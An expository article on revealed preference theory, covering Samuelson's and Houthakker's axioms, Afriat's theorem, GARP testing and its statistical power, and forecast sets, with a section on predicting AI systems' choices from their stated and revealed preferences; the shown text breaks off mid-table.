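# Predicting new choices from revealed preferences, in people and in AI systems

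## What it means to predict choices from past choices

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics concerned with inferring what people want from what they choose. An observer starts with a list of a person's choices and the options available each time, then tries to work out whether the choices are consistent with one another, what ranking of the options could explain them, and what the person will choose next. Economists built the theory to study shoppers, but little of the mathematics depends on the chooser being human, and researchers have recently applied it to AI systems.

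A forecaster has records of thirty shopping trips by one household and wants to predict what it will buy after a tax raises the price of bread. The household has never faced those prices. Revealed preference theory assumes only that the household ranks combinations of goods and buys the highest-ranked one it can afford. Whatever the old purchases imply about that ranking then limits what the household can buy at the new prices. This assumes less than drawing a curve through the old purchases and extending it, which makes the forecast depend heavily on the shape of curve the forecaster chooses.

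### Options, budgets and preferences

An *option* is anything an agent (a person, a household, a machine) could choose, such as a loaf of bread, a holiday, or one of two answers to a question. A *bundle* is a list of quantities, one for each good. For example, three loaves of bread and four boxes of tea make the bundle (3, 4). A *budget* is the set of options the agent can afford at given prices and a given spending limit. With $10 to spend, bread at $2 and tea at $1, the budget includes (3, 4), which costs $10, and (4, 1), which costs $9, but not (5, 1), which costs $11.

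A *preference ordering* ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. It has to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It also has to satisfy *transitivity*, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. AI Impacts (2021), a research group concerned with the future of AI, shows what happens without transitivity. A person who prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple would pay a tiny sum for each of three swaps and end up with the original fruit and less money. Transitivity also matters for prediction, because without it, seeing someone take apples over pears and pears over quinces gives no grounds for guessing how they would choose between apples and quinces.

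A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers, for instance 3 for the apple, 2 for the pear and 1 for the quince. The numbers 100, 5 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters.

The gaps between the numbers start to matter when the options include gambles and the agent's preferences also satisfy a condition called *independence*. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a pear should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or nothing to a coin toss for a pear or nothing. Together with completeness, transitivity and a technical condition on continuity, independence makes the agent an expected-utility maximizer, which means that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities,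 weighted by their probabilities. If the apple, pear and quince have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the agent is indifferent between a pear for certain and a coin toss between the apple and the quince. If the utilities are 100, 5 and 1, the agent prefers the toss.

In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) give the basic principle that a consumer who buys x when y was no more expensive reveals a preference for x over y. Economists then call x *revealed preferred* to y, and they extend the term through chains, so that if x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, x is revealed preferred to z. The shopper who spent $10 on (3, 4) has revealed a preference for it over (4, 1), but her purchase doesn't show whether she prefers it to (5, 1), which she could not afford.

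Suppose that a month later bread costs $4 and tea still costs $1, and she spends $17 on (4, 1) when (3, 4) would have cost $16. She has bought more bread and less tea, even though bread has become more expensive relative to tea, and her two purchases imply opposite rankings of the same two bundles. If she prefers more of these goods to less, no single ranking can explain both purchases. Perhaps she made a mistake, or her tastes changed during the month. The theory assumes that the ranking stays fixed while the observer collects the data, which can easily be false over long periods.

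### From Samuelson to Varian

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938. His weak axiom of revealed preference rules out the direct reversal in the example above. A consumer who reveals a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it can miss longer loops. A consumer might reveal a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x without reversing any one pair. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which rules out loops of any length.

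Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed the observer sees the consumer's entire demand function, which gives what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and spending. This assumption is strange if the goal is prediction, because an observer who knew the whole function would have nothing left to predict.

Sydney Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, circulated as a discussion paper in 1964 and published in a journal in 1967, dealt with a finite list of purchases, which is the only kind of purchase data anyone actually has. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit him with the first necessary and sufficient conditions for such a list to be compatible with utility maximization, a result now known as Afriat's theorem. W. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian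 in 1982 made the argument clearer and gave complete proofs. Varian also named the central condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, if a chain of choices ranks x at least as high as y, then the agent never chose y when x was strictly cheaper. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits the work from Samuelson to Varian with clarifying what the hypothesis of a rational consumer means in terms of behavior.

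Varian's 1982 paper also separated questions that earlier writers had tended not to distinguish. The three that matter most for prediction are whether the agent's choices are consistent with any preference ordering, how much of that ordering the choices determine, and what the agent would choose from a budget it has not yet faced.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. Suppose we have only the shopper's first purchase and want to predict what she will buy with $17 when bread costs $4 and tea $1. A single purchase passes the consistency test trivially because there is no other purchase for it to contradict. It shows that she ranks (3, 4) above the other bundles she could afford that day, but little else about her ordering. Yet it is enough to predict that she will buy fewer than three and a half loaves if she spends all $17 and chooses consistently. Any bundle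 at the new budget with more bread than that would have cost less than $10 at the old prices, so she could have bought it then but chose (3, 4) instead. She can still afford (3, 4), with a dollar to spare. Varian's forecast set, the collection of all choices at a new budget that would be consistent with the past ones, generalizes this reasoning.

The forecast is a range and not a single bundle. Still, it did not require anyone to guess her utility function.

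### Three kinds of prediction

The discussion so far concerned bread and tea, which the shopper had already bought. Forecasts vary in how much the new choice differs from past ones, and it helps to distinguish three cases.

The new case may be a *new combination* of options already seen, such as the same goods at different prices, or a choice between apple and quince after choices between apple and pear and between pear and quince. The axioms apply directly to these forecasts. Past choices give some information about where the options rank in the agent's ordering, and transitivity can let the observer infer how two options rank when the agent has never chosen between them. The observer still has to decide what counts as the same option. Tea for oneself and tea for a visitor may be one good or two, and the observer can't tell which from the price data.

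The new case may involve a *new option*. Suppose the shop begins to sell coffee. Coffee could go anywhere in the shopper's ranking without violating transitivity, so the axioms alone permit any forecast. To narrow the forecast, a forecaster has to add an assumption, usually that the agent values options for their features and that coffee shares some features with tea. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make a fairly modest assumption of this sort. Let A+ be an improved version of A, with more of whatever makes A attractive. They reason that an agent that prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer A+ to B. For example, someone who prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle should also prefer two weeks' holiday to the bicycle.

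That inference relies on transitivity and on the premise that two weeks are better than one, which doesn't follow from any choice axiom. The premise is often safe, but Ajavi and colleagues left out some categories of outcomes, including books, films and games, because extra time spent on these brings diminishing returns and so gives no steady scale from worse to better.

Finally, the forecast may concern *new behavior*, which differs in kind from anything in the record. A shopper's groceries can help predict whether she will return a lost wallet only if the same preferences drive both choices, and consistency among her grocery choices is no evidence that they do. She might rank bundles of food with perfect consistency but decide whether to be honest by following rules, or by considering who is watching. The gap between kinds of behavior can be just as wide in AI systems. In *Will AI Tell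 Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), for example, the values that two language models ranked highest when asked were poor predictors of the actions they chose in written dilemmas.

How far we can expect past choices to predict new kinds of behavior depends partly on what we take a preference to be. If "she prefers tea" only summarizes a pattern in her purchases, it gives us no grounds for predicting anything but purchases. If it describes something in her that produces the purchases, the same thing may well produce other behavior. Economists have often attributed the first view to Samuelson, describing him as a young behaviorist who wanted to rid economics of utility. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) reviews what Samuelson wrote between 1936 and 1940 and finds this description misleading. From about mid-1938, he advocated an approach based on ordinal utility, in which utility numbers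 express only a ranking. This corrects the history but doesn't settle whether past choices can predict other kinds of behavior, because a ranking of bundles covers only bundles, even if the ranking is real.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

Like Afriat's observer, anyone who evaluates an AI system before release can pose only a finite number of questions, and the system will later meet situations that the tests did not include. Ajavi and colleagues argue that trusting another agent requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent, because there is no basis for trust if its choice in one situation gives no indication of its choice in a related one. They think coherent values are probably necessary for an AI system to act safely outside the cases it met in training.

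If a model's preferences are coherent, an evaluator could predict most of its choices from a small fraction of them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), studied the preferences of language models (systems trained to produce text) over 510 outcomes, which form 129,795 pairs. If a model had a strict ordering and never wavered, a standard sorting procedure would find the whole ordering in fewer than 4,100 questions, and the evaluator could infer the other 125,000 or so answers. If the model's preferences obeyed no ordering, the evaluator would have to ask about every pair. Real models give noisy answers, so the actual reduction in questions would be smaller.

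Proponents of the argument mostly accept that it has limits. Coherent values can still be bad, which is why Ajavi and colleagues list reasonableness separately. Choices can also be predictable without following an ordering. For example, a system that always picks the first option listed is easy to predict, even though its choices fit no ordering of the options' contents. Coherence helps specifically with predicting answers about some outcomes from answers about others, when the outcomes themselves determine the choice.

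Consistency on a fixed set of questions may also be too easy to achieve. *Utility Engineering* defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive ones, and a utility function can represent any finite collection of those. Ajavi and colleagues reply that such representations are easy to obtain and that the true test is whether the preferences generalize to new cases. Their objection holds at least for sparse data, since an agent that answers three questions about six different outcomes cannot contradict itself. It is weaker when the questions overlap heavily, because the agent then has many chances to contradict itself. The two groups also disagree about whether current models pass the generalization test.

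Others doubt that we should expect capable systems to be coherent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, called the requirement that a system act only to maximize a utility function an extremely strong constraint on its behavior, and expected it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex. He conjectured, before most of the current evidence on language models existed, that more intelligent agents tend to be *less* coherent. If he is right, forecasts based on a preference ordering would be less accurate for the systems that evaluators worry about most.

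Predicting choices among new options is a separate difficulty. A forecaster can guess that a tea drinker will like coffee because the forecaster is also human and knows roughly what people like about hot drinks. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the more alien an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for humans to predict how they will apply in a given case. An AI system might have a perfectly transitive ordering but group outcomes by features that no human would think to look at, so an evaluator could infer little from the ordering about how the system would rank a new outcome.

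How evaluators gather their data also matters. Economists distinguish preferences revealed by choices from *stated* preferences, which a person reports when asked. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences. They used pairwise elicitation, which means asking a model many questions of the form "which of these two outcomes do you prefer?" and fitting utilities to the answers. A shopper who picks tea gets the tea, but a language model that says it prefers one outcome to another ordinarily receives neither. Evaluators often want to know how the model will act when it is writing code or handling someone's money, which is new behavior in the sense above.

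## Testing whether the choices fit one preference ordering

Anyone who wants to forecast from past purchases should first check whether a single preference ordering could have produced them. When the prices are known, this check is quick and exact.

The test needs one assumption about the shopper's tastes. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function *rationalizes* any purchases, meaning that every purchase maximizes it over the bundles she could afford. Such a function describes a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles. Economists rule this case out by assuming *local non-satiation*, which means that for any bundle, she would prefer some other bundle very close to it. Anyone who would always like slightly more of some good satisfies the assumption.

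### Afriat's theorem

Suppose the observer has n purchases. On occasion i the prices were p_i, all of them above zero, and the shopper bought the bundle x_i. Write p_i·x for what a bundle x costs at the prices p_i, so that at prices (1, 2) the bundle (4, 3) costs 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Afriat's theorem is that four statements about such a list are equivalent, so if one of them is true then all of them are:

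- Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers U_i and positive numbers λ_i, one of each for every purchase, such that U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j) for all i and j.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A utility function is *continuous* if tiny changes in the bundle never make utility jump, and *strictly increasing* if more of any good always raises utility. It is *concave* if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Roughly, this means each extra loaf adds less utility than the one before.

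The formula with U and λ gives the *Afriat inequalities*. Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive them from a shopper with a smooth, concave utility function. Because the function is concave, a straight-line extrapolation from x_j never underestimates the utility of another bundle. If the shopper also spends her money as well as she can, an extra dollar adds the same utility, λ_j, whichever of her usual goods she spends it on. Moving from x_j to x_i therefore changes the extrapolated utility by λ_j for each dollar by which x_i costs more at the prices p_j. The inequality follows because the true utility of x_i, U_i, can't be higher than this extrapolation from U_j. For instance, if x_i cost two dollars less than x_j on occasion j, U_i must be at least 2λ_j lower than U_j.

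That argument derives the numbers from a well-behaved utility function. Afriat also showed how to construct a utility function from any numbers that satisfy the inequalities. The utility of a bundle x is the smallest of the n values U_j + λ_j p_j·(x − x_j), each of which estimates the utility of x by extrapolating from one purchase.

This function explains the purchases. For the bundle x_i, the estimate from purchase i is U_i, and the inequalities guarantee that no other estimate is lower, so the function gives x_i a utility of U_i. Any other bundle she could afford on occasion i cost no more than x_i, so purchase i gives it an estimate of at most U_i. The function takes the smallest estimate, so that bundle's utility is also at most U_i, and she could not have done better than x_i. The function is strictly increasing because all the prices and λs are positive, and it is continuous and concave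 because it is the minimum of several linear functions.

A shopper who maximizes utility satisfies GARP. If a chain of her purchases ranks x at least as high as y, she gets at least as much utility from x as from y. She would then never buy y when x was strictly cheaper, because she could have bought something close to x that she liked more than y.

Getting from GARP to the numbers is the harder direction. The argument is simplest when the comparisons contain no loops. List the purchased bundles from best to worst in an order that agrees with every comparison, and give the top bundle any U and any positive λ. Then work down the list. Set each bundle's U low enough to satisfy the inequalities that the higher bundles impose on it, then its λ high enough to satisfy those it imposes on them. A high enough λ always exists because every higher bundle cost more than this one on the day she bought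 this one. If one hadn't, her purchase would have ranked this bundle above it. GARP permits loops in which all the costs are exactly equal, and these take extra care.

### Running the test

An observer can test GARP with the following procedure, which Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, attribute to Varian:

1. For every pair of purchases i and j, calculate what x_j cost at the prices p_i. If it cost no more than x_i did, mark x_i as directly revealed preferred to x_j.
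2. Extend the marks through chains. Take each purchase k in turn as a possible link, and wherever the marks rank x_i above x_k and x_k above x_j, add a mark that ranks x_i above x_j.
3. For every mark that ranks x_i above x_j, check whether x_i was strictly cheaper than x_j at the prices p_j. A single case of this violates GARP.

The chaining step uses an algorithm that Stephen Warshall published in 1962. For each of the n possible links, it checks about n² pairs, so it takes about n³ steps. With thirty shopping trips, that is about 27,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

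Alternatively, the observer can use a linear-programming solver to find numbers that satisfy the Afriat inequalities or establish that none exist. This has the advantage of estimating a utility for each purchase. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a version with half as many unknowns, which drops the λs and assigns each bundle one number V. V_i must be at least V_j if x_j cost no more than x_i on occasion i, and strictly greater if x_j cost less.

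Two small data sets show a pass and a failure. In both, the shopper spends 10 each time.

| Data set | Prices (bread, tea) | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the set's other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | 10 | 11 |
| A | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | 10 | 11 |
| B | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| B | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In data set A, she couldn't afford either bundle on the day she bought the other, so the procedure adds no marks between them and the data pass. The Afriat inequalities become U_1 ≤ U_2 + λ_2 and U_2 ≤ U_1 + λ_1. Setting both Us to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them, and the utility of b loaves and t boxes of tea is then the smaller of b + 2t − 10 and 2b + t − 10. Both of her bundles have utility 0, and nothing she could afford on either day has higher utility. Setting U_1 to 0.5 also works, so the data don't determine which of the two bundles she prefers.

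In data set B, she bought more of whichever good was more expensive. Each bundle would have cost only 8 on the day she spent 10 on the other, so each bundle is revealed strictly preferred to the other and GARP fails. The inequalities fail too. They require U_1 ≤ U_2 − 2λ_2 and U_2 ≤ U_1 − 2λ_1, and adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Neither example needed the chaining step. To see what chaining adds, suppose the shopper buys bread, tea and jam on three occasions and spends 8 each time. The example uses three goods because with only two, any violation already shows up in some pair of purchases.

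| Prices and purchase | Cost of (2, 0, 2) | Cost of (2, 2, 0) | Cost of (0, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2, 3), bought (2, 0, 2) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Prices (3, 1, 2), bought (2, 2, 0) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Prices (2, 3, 1), bought (0, 2, 2) | 6 | 10 | 8 |

No two of these purchases contradict each other. She ranked (2, 0, 2) above (2, 2, 0) on the first occasion, and when she bought (2, 2, 0) on the second, she couldn't afford (2, 0, 2). The other pairs work the same way. But the second purchase also ranked (2, 2, 0) above (0, 2, 2), so the first two together rank (2, 0, 2) above (0, 2, 2). On the third occasion she paid 8 for (0, 2, 2) when (2, 0, 2) cost 6, which reverses that ranking. The three purchases therefore form a loop and fail GARP.

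### What a pass leaves open

Afriat's theorem implies that if any locally non-satiated utility function explains the purchases, then a continuous, concave and strictly increasing one explains them equally well. No finite list of purchases at fixed prices can therefore show that a shopper's true utility function lacks one of these properties.

You can't tell from choices on straight budget lines whether a person's utility function is concave. Someone who enjoys bread alone and tea alone but dislikes having some of each has a utility function that isn't concave, and on a straight budget line she buys only bread or only tea. Someone who regards the two as interchangeable and buys whichever is the better value has a concave utility function, but could make exactly the same purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that a closely related property, quasi-concavity, becomes testable when budgets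 are not straight, as with bulk discounts. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them.

Smoothness is testable even with straight budgets. A shopper who buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1) passes GARP, but no differentiable utility function explains both purchases. The function's rate of trade-off between bread and tea at that bundle would have to match the price ratio, and it can't match two different ratios. Dziewulski and colleagues report that, roughly speaking, if the purchases contain no loops and different prices always go with different bundles, some infinitely differentiable utility function explains them.

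The test can also go wrong because of how goods are sold or recorded. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a result that a consistent shopper may violate GARP if every good comes only in whole units, though not if she can also buy at least one divisible good, even one the observer doesn't see. Crawford and De Rock describe the opposite problem, where the test can't fail. Varian showed in 1988 that if the record lacks all the prices or all the quantities for one good, the missing numbers can always be filled in so that the data pass. More commonly, household surveys lack only some prices, because they often record a price only when the household buys the good. Such data can still fail the test, because the recorded purchases can contradict each other whatever the missing prices were.

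Even with complete records, a shopper with no stable preferences might pass because she never faced budgets on which her choices could conflict.

### How often a random chooser passes

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a chooser who has no stable preference. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed the measure that most researchers still use. The researcher simulates choosers who pick a point uniformly at random on each budget line, runs the GARP test on each chooser, and counts how many fail. The idea came from Gary Becker, who used random choosers in 1962 to study irrational behavior.

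We can calculate the power by hand for the budgets in data sets A and B. The first budget line runs from ten loaves and no tea to five boxes of tea and no bread. The second runs from five loaves to ten boxes. They cross at three and a third of each. A random chooser violates GARP only by picking fewer than three and a third loaves on the first line and fewer than three and a third boxes on the second, because only then is each choice affordable on the other budget with money to spare. Loaves range from 0 to 10 on the first line and boxes from 0 to 10 on the second, so each event has a probability of one third. Both happen one time in nine, so a random chooser passes eight times in nine, and data set A's pass is very weak evidence that the shopper has stable preferences.

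To take this into account when judging how well a theory does, Crawford and De Rock describe a measure that the game theorist Reinhard Selten argued for. It is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. On our two budgets, even if everyone passed, the score would be only 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. Another measure, the Afriat Power Index, applies to one person's data and measures how much the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. A small change means that the test was sensitive. In data set A, each rejected bundle cost 11 and the shopper spent 10, so raising both budgets by slightly more than 10% would produce a violation.

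Studies of people usually offer far more than two budgets. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated the power of two earlier experiments. In the first, people divided money between themselves and a partner, with different exchange rates between what they gave up and what the partner received. Of the simulated random choosers, 75% violated GARP, compared with 9% of the participants. In the second, people traded off the size of a prize against the probability of winning it, and 91% of the random choosers and 44% of the participants violated GARP. Subtracting the participants' rate from the random choosers' rate, as Selten suggested, gives 0.66 for giving and 0.47 for gambles, so utility maximization does better in the first experiment even though the second was the more demanding test.

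In a larger and more recent study, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), most people violated GARP on a demanding test, but their choices were much more consistent than random ones. The study covers 1,055 people who each chose from 22 budgets. Only 28.2% had no violations, but the average score across all participants was 0.941 on the efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when violations are smaller. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9. The participants' supermarket purchases, over 24 budgets each, gave similar results, with 15.5% free of violations and an average score of 0.946.

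In other recent designs, random choosers almost never pass. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave a budget test to both people and a language model, and 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) studies surveys in which respondents may prefer a moderate amount to a larger one. Respondents moved sliders along budget lines, and none of the simulated random respondents fitted the model perfectly.

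Without figures like these, it's hard to compare pass rates between studies. In two older experiments that Andreoni and colleagues list, 57% of people violated GARP when choosing from ten budgets over eight goods, and 30% did when choosing from five budgets over six varieties of orange juice. The second group may have been more consistent, or may just have had fewer opportunities to contradict themselves.

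### Choosing budgets that can catch a contradiction

Two purchases can contradict each other only if their budget lines cross. If one budget contains the whole of the other, any pair of choices passes the test. Many real records look like this. Andreoni and colleagues cite work by Blundell, Browning and Crawford, who noted that GARP tests on annual household data may be weak because incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly stable, so each year's budget largely contains the last year's. Blundell and colleagues addressed this by estimating from survey data how households' purchases change with income, then using those estimates to work out what the households would have bought at the spending levels that make the test most demanding.

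An experimenter can choose the budgets. Suppose the shopper spends the same amount each time, and the price ratio is 1 to r on one occasion and r to 1 on the other. A random chooser then violates GARP with probability 1/(1 + r)². This is the one in nine from above when r = 2, and it rises to about 23% when r = 1.1. No pair of budgets can raise it above 25%. But as the two budget lines become more similar, the violations become smaller. The worst violation wastes half of the shopper's money on one occasion when r = 2, but only about 9% when r = 1.1, which an ordinary slip could explain.

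Adding budgets therefore improves the test more than adjusting two of them. Ten budgets form 45 pairs, any of which might produce a contradiction, and they also allow longer loops. Because those pairs share budgets, the chances of contradictions in different pairs aren't independent, so the observer can't multiply them together. *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) gives a simple formula for the minimum power that uses only sets of independent comparisons. For example, if the shopper faces our two price lists at five different spending levels, the ten budgets can be split into five pairs that share no budgets. A random chooser will contradict themselves on at least one of those pairs about 45% of the time, and the true power is higher because the test also uses the other 40 pairs.

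Budgets should also cross near the bundles people choose. Andreoni and colleagues illustrate this with four pairs of budgets for the experiment on giving. One pair doesn't cross at all, and another meets only at the corners, where a violation is possible but very unlikely. A third pair crosses in the middle of the diagram, but few people chose bundles there. The last pair crosses away from the middle but near the bundles many people picked, so it would be more likely than the others to detect inconsistent people.

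Bronars's method assumes that choices are spread evenly along each budget line, so its estimate of power doesn't depend on where participants actually chose. Andreoni and colleagues prefer to build simulated choosers from real choices. For each budget, they pick one of the choices that participants made, so the simulated chooser is realistic on each budget but has no consistent preferences across budgets. In their example with two participants and two budgets, this method gives a power of 25% when the participants chose near the point where the budget lines cross and zero when they chose far from it. Bronars's method gives about 12% in both cases. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), which reports an experiment with ten budgets for each type of problem, used both benchmarks with 10,000 simulated data sets each and judged the design's power to be reasonable.

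Resampling real choices can make a test look more powerful than it is when participants have different preferences. Suppose half the participants love bread and half love tea. Mixing their choices creates simulated people who love bread on one budget and tea on the next, which hardly anyone does. Andreoni and colleagues suggest drawing mainly from participants who made similar choices on the other budgets. All these methods still measure power against one particular alternative to utility maximization, but Crawford and De Rock point out that there are many alternatives and no obvious benchmark.

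### How large a departure the data can detect

A forecaster is more likely to face a nearly consistent shopper than a random one, and would like to know how many purchases it takes to detect the inconsistency. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, address this question without specifying a particular alternative to utility maximization. They assume that a small change in prices or income changes what the person buys by at most some fixed multiple of that change, and that the observer samples budgets at random. They measure a person's departure from utility maximization by the average distance between what she buys and what the closest utility maximizer would buy.

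They argue that with enough purchases, any utility-maximizing choice rule that fits the data must be close to the person's real rule, even at budgets she never faced. So if her real rule is far from every utility-maximizing rule, then with high probability none of them fits the data and she fails the test. They use bounds from learning theory to relate the number of purchases, the size of her departure from utility maximization, and the probability of detecting it, so that fixing any two gives a guarantee about the third.

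They also ran simulations with four goods. They started with shoppers who spend constant shares of their income on each good, added distortions of varying size that no utility maximizer would show, and recorded how many purchases the test needed to reject 90% of the distorted shoppers. Small distortions required many purchases. In the trend they fitted to the results, halving the size of the distortion raises the required number of purchases by a little under 40%.

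In the same simulations, a test of expected utility, a stricter theory, needed many fewer purchases than the GARP test to detect equally small departures. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that GARP may appear to succeed partly because its test has limited ability to detect small departures, and that expected utility may often fail in experiments partly because its test is sensitive to negligible ones. If they are right, the fact that people often pass GARP and fail expected utility is weaker evidence than it seems about which theory is closer to the truth.

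They acknowledge that their theorems are hard to apply directly, because an observer would need to know the fixed multiple and the distribution of the sampled prices. The simulated prices also varied more than prices usually do in real data, which favors the test. Detecting the same departures in real shopping data will probably require longer records than the simulated ones.

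## Forecasting the choice at a new budget

If the shopper's purchases pass the GARP test, many utility functions explain them, and these functions can give different rankings of bundles she has never bought. Varian's approach keeps all of them. If every function ranks one bundle above another, or rules out a certain choice, the observer can draw that conclusion without knowing which function is hers. When the functions give different answers, her purchases alone don't determine which is right.

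Varian applied this approach to forecasting and to *recoverability*, the problem of working out how the shopper ranks bundles she has never bought.

### Ranking a bundle she has never bought

In data set A, the shopper bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), spending 10 each time. She has never bought (5, 2), but her purchases show how she ranks it against some other bundles.

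| Bundle | Compared with (5, 2) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Better | She bought it when (5, 2) cost only 9 |
| (4.5, 2.5) | Better | It is halfway between (4, 3) and (5, 2) |
| (6, 1) | Worse | (5, 2) is halfway between (6, 1) and (4, 3), and she bought (4, 3) when (6, 1) cost only 8 |
| (8, 1) | Undetermined | |
| (3, 4) | Undetermined | |

The second and third rows assume a concave utility function, so a bundle halfway between two others has at least their average utility. Since (4, 3) is better than (5, 2), the bundle halfway between them must also be better than (5, 2). The bundle (5, 2) is itself halfway between (4, 3) and (6, 1), so it must be better than the worse of the two.

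The same reasoning ranks whole regions of bundles against (5, 2). Apart from (5, 2) itself, every bundle with at least as much of both goods as some mixture of (4, 3) and (5, 2) is better, and every bundle with no more of either good than some point on the straight line from (5, 2) to (7, 0) is worse. Bundles in the gap between these regions could be better, worse or just as good. An *indifference curve* through (5, 2), which connects the bundles she likes exactly as much, has to stay inside the gap. Crawford and De Rock show that with only one observed purchase, the gap can be wide enough to fit indifference curves of very different shapes.

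No other analysis of the same two purchases could narrow the gap. For example, the utility function that explained data set A in the previous section, the smaller of b + 2t − 10 and 2b + t − 10, gives (8, 1) a utility of 0 and (5, 2) a utility of −1. Another function explains the same purchases equally well but gives the opposite ranking. To construct it, we can add an imaginary third purchase in which she buys (5, 2) for 24 at prices (2, 7). She couldn't have afforded either of her old bundles with that budget, so all three purchases satisfy GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains all three. That function ranks (5, 2) above (8, 1), because (8, 1) would have cost only 23. We therefore can't determine from her two real purchases which bundle she prefers.

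Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, prove that this holds in general. Every concave, increasing utility function that explains the purchases ranks x above y if x is a weighted average of bundles revealed to be at least as good as y, with at least one revealed to be strictly better. Otherwise, some such function ranks y at least as high as x. These revealed rankings include those that follow through chains of comparisons, or because one bundle contains more of every good than another. The proof starts from Varian's method, which searches for prices at which the consumer could have bought x without contradicting her record or revealing a strict preference for x over y. If no such prices exist, x must be better than y.

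The second and third rows of the table depend on the assumption of concavity, which purchases at fixed prices can't test. Someone who dislikes having some of each good might make both purchases in data set A and still prefer (5, 2) to (4.5, 2.5). Forecasts of purchases don't depend on this assumption as long as the new budget line is straight, because by Afriat's theorem concavity doesn't rule out any purchases that GARP allows.

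### The forecast set

The forecast set contains every bundle x that costs exactly what the shopper will spend at the new budget and that satisfies GARP together with her past purchases. An observer can find it in three steps:

1. Find the past bundles that she could afford at the new budget. If she buys x instead, she reveals that she likes x at least as much as each of them.
2. Add any past bundles that these ones outrank, directly or through chains. She must like x at least as much as those too.
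3. For every past bundle x_j on the resulting list, require that x was not strictly cheaper than x_j on the day she bought x_j.

If the new prices are p and she will spend m, the forecast set is therefore the set of bundles x with no negative quantities that satisfy

- p·x = m, and
- p_j·x ≥ p_j·x_j for every past bundle x_j on the list.

The second condition becomes a strict inequality if any comparison linking x to x_j left money to spare. For example, the forecast in the first section was *fewer than* three and a half loaves because she could have bought her old bundle with a dollar left over.

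All these conditions are linear in x, because the past prices and bundles are known. An observer can therefore use a linear-programming solver to find the most and the least of any good that she might buy. The set is also convex, so any mixture of two possible forecasts is itself a possible forecast. It contains at least one bundle if and only if the past purchases satisfy GARP. A later section deals with purchases that violate GARP.

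Take data set A and suppose the new prices are (1, 1) and she has 7 to spend. Both of her old bundles cost exactly 7, so both go on the list. If she buys b loaves, she buys 7 − b boxes of tea. That bundle would have cost 14 − b on the first occasion and 7 + b on the second, and neither cost can be below 10. So b must be between 3 and 4, whereas the budget alone would allow anything from 0 to 7.

Now suppose the prices are (1, 4) and she has 10 to spend. Her old bundles would cost 16 and 19, so she can afford neither and the list is empty. She might spend all her money on ten loaves, on two and a half boxes of tea, or on any combination in between. The forecast set is the whole budget line, as it would be without any data.

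Step 2 of the procedure had no effect in these examples because they have only two goods, but it matters in the previous section's three-good example. There, the shopper bought (2, 0, 2) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 0) at prices (3, 1, 2). Suppose we use only those two purchases to forecast what she will buy with 8 at prices (2, 3, 1). She could afford (2, 0, 2) for 6, so her new choice must have cost more than 8 at the first prices. This rules out 31% of the possible choices, by area of the budget triangle. She couldn't afford (2, 2, 0), but her first purchase showed that she prefers (2, 0, 2) to it, so her new choice must also have cost more than 8 at the second prices. The two conditions together rule out 40%. Only the second condition rules out (0, 2, 2), the purchase that completed the loop in that example.

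### Near and far from past budgets

A forecast depends heavily on how much the shopper has to spend, even when prices stay the same. The following table gives the forecast for data set A at prices (1, 1) and different levels of spending.

| Spending | Loaves she could afford | Loaves in the forecast set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
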